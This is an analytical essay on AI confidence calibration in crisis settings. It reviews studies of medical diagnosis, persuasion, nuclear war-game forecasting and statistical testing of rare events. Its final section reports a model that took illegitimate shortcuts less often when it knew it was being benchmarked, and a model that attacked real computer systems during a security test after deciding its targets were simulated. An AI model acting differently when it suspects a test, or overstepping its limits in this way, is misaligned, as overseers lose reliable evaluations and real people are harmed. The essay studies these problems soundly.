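People in a crisis often have to make judgments with facts missing, and a good adviser should notice this and become less confident. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings of increasing strength, from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a caution that the information might be insufficient for diagnosis with certainty.

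The warnings had little effect on accuracy. GPT-5 answered 83% of questions correctly without a warning and 84% with the strongest one. Average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The warnings were false alarms, because the questions hadn't changed, so a drop in confidence was not justified for a model that could detect that nothing was missing. The researchers nevertheless see the small drop as a failure to recognise uncertainty. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a large drop would have made its calibration worse. The warnings did help GPT-4o-mini, which was overconfident. The share of questions it got wrong while at least 80% confident fell from 25% to 16%.

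In the other half of the study, the researchers removed the right option from each question and added "insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only correct choice.

| | Confidence, right option present | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong and highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
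| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

(The fifth model, a small Llama, also did badly, but its published figures include more highly confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o and picked a wrong diagnosis on 81% of the questions. But it was highly confident in less than a quarter of those wrong answers, compared with more than two-thirds for GPT-4o. A doctor who double-checked every answer below 80% confidence would have caught most of GPT-5's errors. Still, its confidence fell by only 12 points, which is small given that its accuracy dropped from 83% to 19%.

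The test measured whether models notice that every listed diagnosis is wrong, not whether they notice that the patient's record is incomplete. The question still contained all the clinical facts, so a model that worked out the right diagnosis and didn't find it on the list might reasonably have thought "insufficient information" was also false. A test closer to an emergency would remove a blood result or a symptom and compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy.

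### Hearsay

Early reports in a crisis often come second-hand. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much models discount such reports. Each model read a short description of a situation and estimated the probability of a related statement, then estimated it again after reading one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if a water-splashing festival is nearby. The new information followed either the words "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

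Jhang ran the experiment on 15 combinations of models and settings, including several recent commercial models. In 13 of them, estimates moved an average of 2 to 9 points less in the expected direction after "Someone said that". The table shows the average change in probability for three of the newer models.

| | Opposing fact | Opposing hearsay | Supporting fact | Supporting hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
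| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |

It is sensible to give less weight to an anonymous report, but nobody knows how much less, so these figures don't measure calibration or accuracy. All three models discounted hearsay more when it counted against the statement. If they treated alarms the same way, a rumour that a missile had been seen would keep nearly all its weight, while a rumour that the radar was faulty would lose up to a third. This difference needs a separate test, because Jhang noticed it only after seeing the results and one small model, OLMo-2, showed the opposite pattern.

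### Criticism, repetition and persuasion

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning has a fairly small effect on stated confidence. Xia and colleagues found that rewording the request for confidence mattered more than rewording the request for an answer, and that smaller models were less stable. A change of tone can have a more systematic effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short remarks placed before questions raised the stated confidence of three small open models, whether the remarks were critical, approving or irrelevant. The models' stated confidence also became less closely related to their token probabilities. Telling the models to report a figure that matched those probabilities made no significant difference.

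A frightened or angry officer might therefore get a more confident reply than a calm officer would, without any more evidence to support it. But the remarks in this experiment were about the model, not an emergency, so real distress in a prompt could have a different effect.

Pushing a model towards a wrong answer can affect its accuracy as well as its confidence. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models answered a question and then saw text that favoured another option. When a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one, it had typically given the correct answer a token probability of 90% and the wrong one 6%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong one 92% on average. Much of this happened even when the prompt didn't attribute the wrong answer to anyone, and repeating the answer's text could have much the same effect as saying that a majority of people supported it. Initial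 confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change (AUROC 0.62).

If a duty officer pastes several messages into the prompt that all repeat one mistaken report, the model may adopt the mistake and be at least as confident in it as it was in the correct answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks only the final confidence, because they would see no sign of the error.

A model's stated confidence can give some warning that it is about to change its answer under pressure. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers tried to talk models out of their answers over several rounds of conversation. For answers that eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each round until the change. Confidence stayed high for answers that didn't change. An operator who recorded confidence after every message might notice the decline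 before the answer changed.

However, asking models for their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini's share of unchanged answers fell by 49 percentage points. It may be safer to ask for confidence in a separate conversation, which would also keep the officer's arguments from influencing the figure.

None of these experiments told a model that it had thirty seconds or that thousands of lives depended on its answer. An operator could test such wording by running a set of past alarms through the model with and without it. Since the wording contains no evidence about any alarm, the model's probabilities should stay the same. If they change, the operator would need to compare both sets of probabilities with the outcomes, because replies could sound more cautious whether calibration improved, worsened or stayed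 the same.

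## How did models forecast in simulated nuclear crises?

In simulated nuclear crises, three leading models often predicted the other side's next move fairly closely but sometimes missed a sudden escalation by a wide margin. The published results don't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong, so they measure forecast error, not calibration. In other simulations, models often gave different advice when researchers repeated the same question. The prompts described enormous stakes, but nobody was in danger. The deadlines were counted in game turns, so they didn't reduce the time a model had to reason.

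### A forecast before every move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its own abilities. It then predicted the opponent's next move and rated its confidence in that prediction as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose its own move, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait and react.

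The models chose from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. If $f_t$ is the predicted option and $a_t$ the actual one, then

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}|a_t - f_t|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(a_t - f_t).$$

A positive bias means that the model expected more restraint than it met.

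| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (approximate) | 190 | 280 | 180 |
| Average error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Bias | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| At least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Claude had the smallest average error and almost no bias. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too little. Early in one game, for example, GPT-5.2 predicted that Claude would make limited border incursions (50), but Claude moved tactical nuclear weapons forward (175).

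Payne didn't measure calibration, because neither the main results nor the appendices report how often forecasts came true at each level of confidence. GPT-5.2 may have made most of its errors when its confidence was high, or when it was low, in which case a commander would have had reason to be careful. Payne recorded the ratings and put the full results online, so another researcher could check. But "high" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so the ratings would be better suited to measuring discrimination than calibration.

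### How far is 85 points?

The average errors are hard to interpret because the scale is unevenly spaced. Most conventional military options are 10 points apart, while a threat to destroy major cities (850) and a final warning before doing so (950) are 100 points apart. An error of about 85 points could therefore mean predicting a diplomatic protest when the actual move was air strikes deep inside the country. Near the top of the scale, the same error is smaller than the gap between those two threats.

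The count of forecasts within 50 points has the same problem. A forecast of border incursions counts as accurate whether the opponent sends a formal protest (3) or bombs distant military bases (90).

A model's score also depends on how calm its games were. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125). Claude's game against itself lasted only seven turns and escalated to a threat against cities. The averages may therefore favor GPT-5.2 over Claude more than they would if both had faced the same opponents.

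Some moves were impossible to predict because the software replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one 46 times, to imitate technical failures and miscommunication. Payne doesn't say whether the forecasts were scored against the original choice or its replacement. He also doesn't report how well a simple rule would have done, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much skill the forecasts required.

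### One turn before the deadline

In one game, Claude and GPT-5.2 faced each other over a disputed territory, with a limit of 12 turns. On turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points of territory, and a lead of 5 would have won the game outright. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without following through, but added that "desperation may override those constraints". It still predicted only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion (250). GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won.

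Claude's forecast was 600 points too low. A miss that large adds only about 3 points to the average error across 190 forecasts, so a model could look accurate overall and still be badly wrong on the turn that decides the game.

Payne concludes that the models could recognise a danger without being able to work it into their forecasts. That may be right, but the format allowed only one prediction per turn. Suppose Claude thought there was a 70% chance of a demonstration and a 30% chance of a threat against cities. Predicting the demonstration would give an expected error of

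$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 600 = 180 \text{ points.}$$

A compromise forecast of limited nuclear use (450) would have an expected error of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 400 = 260 points. The best single forecast would therefore be the restrained one, even for a perfectly calibrated model that assigned a substantial probability to escalation. Repeating that forecast in many such situations would give the model a bias of +180.

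GPT-5.2's bias of +43 is therefore weak evidence that its underlying beliefs were too optimistic. At least half of that bias comes from the 11% of forecasts that were 200 or more points too low. Payne's better argument is that GPT-5.2 kept predicting restraint as evidence against that prediction built up. To settle the question, researchers would need to ask the model for the probability of each possible move, or at least of a large escalation.

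Payne describes several similar failures in deadline games, including two in which Gemini predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out over the first 18 turns. Each model received a summary of its opponent's last five turns, which is a good guide only while the opponent keeps behaving the same way.

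These examples, like the 1962 estimate on Cuba, are memorable because the forecasts failed. A fair test would also count the times a model mentioned the danger, predicted restraint and was right. The published averages also don't show that deadlines made forecasts worse. The main text presents them as results from games without deadlines, but the appendix gives the same figures for all 21 games, and the paper gives no separate average for the deadline games.

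### Admitting to overconfidence

The models sometimes wrote that they might be overconfident but went ahead anyway. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", and on the same turn it threatened to destroy the opponent's cities. In an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but hadn't turned this into better predictions, and it continued with the restrained play that was losing the game. In a deadline game, it wrote that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations, and six turns later it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes.

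The prompt required a self-assessment every turn, so these remarks may show only that the models can write plausible self-criticism on request. Going ahead may still be reasonable if every alternative looks worse, but an adviser who suspects that she is overconfident should lower her stated confidence.

Payne doesn't report whether the models' confidence ratings fell on the turns when they made these admissions. He also had the models rate their own forecasting ability, but doesn't compare those ratings with their errors. So if a model tells an officer that it may be overconfident, the officer can't assume it has already adjusted its forecast or confidence.

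### Only 21 games, and no people

The 329 turns provide less evidence than 329 independent turns would, because turns within a game depend on one another. Each model took part in only 13 games, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The effect of deadlines is especially uncertain because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. The deadline games included an expected nuclear attack, in which the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and a plot to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 points in open-ended games to 200 in deadline games, but the scenarios may have contributed to the rise, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would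 help separate them.

No people played, so nobody knows whether an experienced diplomat would have had a smaller average error than Claude's 85 points. The models were also predicting other models, and they might not predict a human leader as well. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models and not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis.

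Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter each other. If this text also affected forecasts, models should expect too much escalation from their opponents. Gemini did, but GPT-5.2 expected too little, so the training text can't fully explain the forecasting errors.

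An older study did include people, but it compared their choices, not their forecasts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams. They found no statistically significant difference between the experts and GPT-3.5 in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the study could have missed some real differences.

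The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A planner using one of these models to predict a foreign leader's behavior might have got nearly the same forecast for a cautious leader as for a reckless one. Payne's models did describe different opponents differently, but they could observe each opponent's moves.

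### The same crisis, asked again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how stable eight models' advice was in 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and whether extra sentences stressed the danger, then ran each version five times. Each time, the model recommended one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

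| | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

(A nuclear answer here means threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them. Nearly all of these answers were threats.)

On about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so the advice an officer received would depend on which run they saw. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts on which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which could have caused some of the variation, but the models showed only a slight preference for options in particular positions in these scenarios.

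If two options seem about equally good, a model may reasonably recommend one on some runs and the other on the rest. The danger is that an officer who asks only once sees a single firm recommendation and doesn't learn that the model's advice varies, which repeating the question would reveal. Consistent advice isn't necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses to compare with, so they could measure the consistency of the advice but couldn't judge its quality.

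Three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often when given sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. Unlike the penalties in the scoring tests by Wang and colleagues, these sentences described a danger that might justify a different decision, so a shift in the recommendations doesn't show that the models judged the facts less accurately.

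A fairer test of consistency changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) ran such a test with a simulated crisis over Taiwan in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. The models wrote recommendations freely, and software scored how much each pair of replies differed, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37.

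When the researchers repeated an identical prompt at the default setting for randomness, all five models gave replies that differed by more than synonyms or sentence order would explain. The researchers also turned off random sampling for four OpenAI models and reworded the prompt. The replies still differed in substance, but less than when the same prompt was repeated at the default setting. An officer using these models would therefore have seen more inconsistency from ordinary randomness than from rewording a question. However, the models are old, and two replies can score as different because they emphasise different parts of a compatible plan.

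A short addition to a prompt can reduce escalation much more when it tells the model what to think about than when it only summarises research. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports a 14-day war game in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, played eight countries. Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 lowered the average escalation score by 8% when the words summarised research on escalation, 28% when they asked the model to weigh its goals against the risks, and 57% when they asked it to consider ways to de-escalate. Making the sampling almost completely predictable lowered the score by 48%.

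Elbaum and Panter see this as good news because users can restrain a model without technical skill. But neither a reminder to consider de-escalation nor a change in sampling adds any information about the crisis. If either can halve the score, an officer can't treat a mild recommendation as evidence that the danger is small. The result comes from one weak model and ten runs of each version, so a newer model may be less sensitive to these changes. A planning team could test such a reminder as it would test urgent wording, by checking that it doesn't change the model's estimated probability of an attack.

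## Can confidence about rare events be tested in advance?

Confidence about rare events can be tested only partly in advance. A few dozen cases are often enough to show that an adviser or a model is grossly overconfident. But confirming a claim such as "99.9% sure" takes thousands of similar cases, which crises don't provide. Mathematical guarantees and simulations can help, but only if the test cases resemble the real ones, which nobody can fully check beforehand.

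### Why a good average proves little

Suppose a control room tests a model on 10,000 alarms, of which 100 come from crises. The model says it is 90% sure of every verdict. It is right about 90% of the routine alarms but only 60% of the crisis alarms. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed the weighted average for the two groups:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} \le 0.99 \times \text{ECE}_{\text{routine}} + 0.01 \times \text{ECE}_{\text{crisis}}.$$

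The 30-point gap in the crisis cases therefore adds at most 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. Even the negligible difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the 200-question test was more than five times as large.

The crisis cases may add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose the model's confidence averages 90% across 10,000 alarms, and it is right about 8,940 of the 9,900 routine alarms (90.3%) and 60 of the 100 crisis alarms. It is then right 9,000 times in 10,000, so its ECE is zero. The maximum calibration error is also zero because all the alarms share one bin.

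The control room should therefore score crisis alarms separately, but it must select them by something known at the time, such as the type of sensor. If it scored only the nights when an attack came, an adviser who always said 100% would get a perfect Brier score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence had an average error of 0.64, while an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts averaged 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

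The public tends to judge forecasters this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015. Forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have a good reason to exaggerate every risk.

### What a few cases can reveal

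Suppose an adviser has given 20 independent verdicts at 95% confidence, and the control room will call her overconfident if three or more are wrong. If she is calibrated, the chance of that is

$$1 - \left(0.95^{20} + 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} + 190 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95^{18}\right) \approx 7.5\%.$$

Suppose an adviser gives 20 verdicts, each with 95% confidence, and fails a calibration test if three or more are wrong. The test would wrongly fail about one in 13 calibrated advisers and pass about 40% of overconfident advisers who are right only 85% of the time. With 100 verdicts and a limit of nine errors, it would wrongly fail 2.8% of the calibrated advisers and pass 5.5% of the overconfident ones. At one crisis a year, collecting 100 verdicts would take a century.

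Larger gaps between confidence and accuracy are easier to detect. Adviser B was 90% confident that each of ten alarms from the new sensors was real, but only five were. For a calibrated adviser, five or fewer would be real less than 0.2% of the time.

Very high confidence is the hardest to check, because even an overconfident adviser will rarely be wrong. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

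$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

A record of $n$ cases without an error gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% at this confidence level takes 2,995 cases without an error, or about 4,740 cases if one goes wrong. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of about three billion runs without a failure.

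The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that something won't happen. An adviser who puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% each night would need more than eight years without an attack to support that figure.

The table shows how often a perfect record would occur by luck.

| True error rate | 20 cases | 250 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
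| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 78% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 81% | 37% |

A record without errors may hardly change a reasonable person's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. By Kaur's figures, 520 cases without an error would lower the probability of the 1-in-1,000 rate from 50% to about 44%, while one error in the 520 cases would raise it to about 61%.

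All these calculations assume independent cases, but test writers often produce many variations on one scenario. If $m$ cases share each scenario and their results have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the number of independent cases is the total number of cases divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 25 versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 simulated alarms provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones.

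### Failures nobody has seen yet

A crisis may also bring a kind of failure that never occurred in testing. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance of this from the number of kinds that occurred only once. If 30 kinds of failure each occurred once in 1,000 cases, the chance that the next case will bring a new kind is about 3%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that lets a tester check the estimated chance of a new kind of failure after every case and stop when it is low enough. They tried it on real sessions with coding agents, which had failed in 538 different ways. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The guarantee requires test cases from real use, or at least knowledge of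 how much more likely each case is in real use than in the test, and nobody has that knowledge for a crisis that hasn't happened.

Other methods extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often a model will misbehave when it receives up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, but the extra queries are of the same kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable predictions for unseen queries, but these came from the same pool of 309 queries, each worded 25 ways. These methods are useful for a busy service that handles many more queries of a familiar kind, but they don't cover new conditions, such as a new type of sensor.

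### What formal guarantees cover

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability, and guarantees that the set will contain the truth with a chosen frequency. For a frequency of 90%, an operator could take 99 old alarms with known causes and score each one, with a higher score the less probability the model gave to the true cause. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new alarm, the operator scores every possible cause the same way and lists those that score no higher than the cut-off, for example "attack or sensor fault".

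The guarantee assumes that the old and new alarms are exchangeable, meaning the 100 alarms were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new alarm's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse model just produces longer lists.

However, the guarantee is an average over all new cases. If 1% of alarms come from crises, the lists could contain the true cause for 90.9% of routine alarms and for none of the crisis alarms, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Using only past crises to set the cut-off would avoid this problem but create another. For a guarantee of $1-\alpha$, the cut-off is the old score with rank

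$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 past crises, any guarantee above about 95% would need a 21st score, which doesn't exist, so the list would have to include every possible cause. A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 past crises.

Exchangeability can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, changing only how coarsely the software rounded a model's numbers and how evenly the model spread its probability over answers. On one set of difficult questions, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to set the cut-off. When the settings differed, the lists contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% for the worst mismatch. An operator who changed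 the settings to save memory during an emergency could lose the guarantee without noticing.

If the operator knows which settings might occur, using the most cautious of their cut-offs restores the guarantee but makes the lists longer. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for a change of subject by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new one. With this method, the lists contained the correct answer at closer to the promised frequency, but it needs old questions similar enough to be informative.

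Zollo and colleagues also prove that their agreement-based correction brings confidence closer to the true rate of agreement as the number of cases grows, provided that the new cases come from the same source. But halving the bound on the remaining error takes more than 64 times as many cases, and the proof doesn't cover correctness.

Multicalibration, a standard that computer scientists introduced in 2018, addresses the problem of averages more directly. It asks for calibration within every group $g$ on a list that the analyst chooses in advance:

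$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{case in } g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } g.$$

Adviser B would fail this test if the list included "alarms from new sensors". The control room could then correct B's confidence separately for each type of sensor. But if nobody thought to list the new sensors, or if none of the past alarms came from them, the test couldn't detect the problem.

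If an analyst tested every imaginable group, each would contain few cases, and some would look bad by chance. Among 1,000 groups of ten alarms, a perfectly calibrated adviser would probably have one or two that looked as bad as B's new sensors. The analyst must therefore decide in advance which differences are likely to matter in a crisis, and this choice can't be derived mathematically.

### Substitutes for real crises

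An organisation that has faced too few real crises can test confidence on similar events. Near misses are attractive because they involve real equipment and real fear, but they may all turn out the same way. Every warning of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, so an adviser who always dismissed such warnings would have a perfect record. These cases can show whether advisers believe false alarms too readily, but not whether they would recognise a real attack. Organisations also learn mainly of mistakes that somebody caught in time, so their records of near misses may make advisers look better than they are.

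Simulations can include both real and false alarms, and the designer knows which are which. They can also vary stakes and deadlines separately, which Payne's nuclear games did not do. However, the designer chooses how common real attacks are, and people or models that learn to judge alarms where attacks are common will be too confident that an alarm is real where attacks are rare. This is easy to correct if the simulated and real rates are both known, but nobody knows the real rate of nuclear attacks.

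The simulated cases may also differ from real ones in ways that are harder to correct. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests for testing models with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of wording similarity, the test requests scored about three times as high against one another as against the real queries. This may not be a flaw, because the test writers were trying to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But without some reason to think that test and real cases produce errors at similar rates, a test without errors puts no limit on errors in real use, and a model that passed every test with the old sensors could still fail every time with the new ones.

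Related cases are the easiest to collect. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* offers some support for using them, since all 19 classes of officials were overconfident, and almost any subset of the questions gave similar results. The officials were overconfident about both present facts and future events, so Friedman argues that surveys about facts, which take minutes, can reveal biases that matter for forecasts, which can take months to score.

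But Kelly and Mandel's opposite findings on two tasks about cities suggest that such results may carry over better between subjects than between tasks. A survey of intuition might therefore predict an officer's ten-minute judgment of an alarm better than an agency's week-long assessment. Models can also do well on one subject and badly on another. For example, the probe trained on mathematics did badly on programming tasks.

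Experts can also choose a reference class, a set of past cases they think the new one belongs to, and start from how often the event happened in that set. Sherman Kent's board did something like this in 1962 when it noted that the Soviet Union had never placed such missiles abroad. If there had been 15 earlier opportunities to do so, a record of 0 in 15 would be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a true rate as high as 18%. That record alone couldn't have justified 90% confidence that there would be no missiles in Cuba.

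Choosing the class also takes judgment. The board could have counted all the Soviet Union's allies or only those that the United States had recently tried to invade, and the second class would have been almost empty. If several experts choose their classes independently and get very different rates, the commander can use the spread to judge roughly how uncertain the starting estimate is. If they all choose the same wrong class, their agreement will make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

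### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which could make simulations less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

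Such suspicion can affect what a model does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much behaviour changed or in which direction. peralice (2026) measured such a change in a small experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. When a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, was told that its task was part of a benchmark on agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one artificial setting, and peralice calls the result tentative.

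Older open models react to such wording too, though less consistently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that calling a harmful request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Calling the situation real, or saying a grader would assess the reply, lowered average compliance by about 5 points. Only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a clear effect.

None of these experiments measured calibration, so the idea that suspicion changes a model's confidence is a conjecture. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, from one small open model. Wording typical of a test made the model reason at greater length with little gain in accuracy, and wording that praised caution reduced its confident errors. If a model assumes that graders value caution, it might express more doubt in a simulated crisis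 than in a real one, so the simulation would understate its overconfidence. It could also be more careless in a simulation because nothing is at stake.

A model might also mistake a real crisis for a test. Nearly all the nuclear emergencies people describe to models are invented, so a model that put the chance of a test at 99% could be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong when the emergency was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which a model tried to attack real people's computer systems during a security test. In replications, the model often decided that the people were simulated and gave invalid reasons.

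It is difficult to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its developer's model expresses suspicion in tests and in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. A more direct check would present the same past alarms as live cases and as an exercise, and compare the probabilities the model gives. Even this would leave some doubt if the model could recognise the "live" cases as old ones.

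### Long careers and short-lived versions

People and models both have few real crises to be tested on, but they have different advantages. A person can build up a record over years, as weather forecasters do, and the same person will be on duty in a crisis. However, records of serious judgments are short. By the rule of three, the 1,514 Canadian forecasts would have justified confidence of only about 99.8%, even if all of them had been certain and correct. Most of them also concerned less urgent matters than an incoming missile.

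Researchers can use simulations to test confidence about rare events more easily in models than in people. An officer who judged 30 simulated alarms a day would need 100 working days to get through 3,000, and would probably change in that time by learning, tiring or ceasing to take the alarms seriously. A model can judge all 3,000 quickly, starting afresh with each one. Researchers can also give it the same alarm with different stakes or deadlines, whereas a person would remember the alarm.

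But, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns, such a record applies only to the model version that was tested, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's results suggest that it may not hold after a change of settings either. Repeating a simulated test for each version takes little effort if the control room keeps its cases private, so that they don't end up in a later model's training data. A record in real crises is harder to build. If the room meets one crisis a year and the developer replaces the model every six months, at least half the versions will never be used in a crisis.
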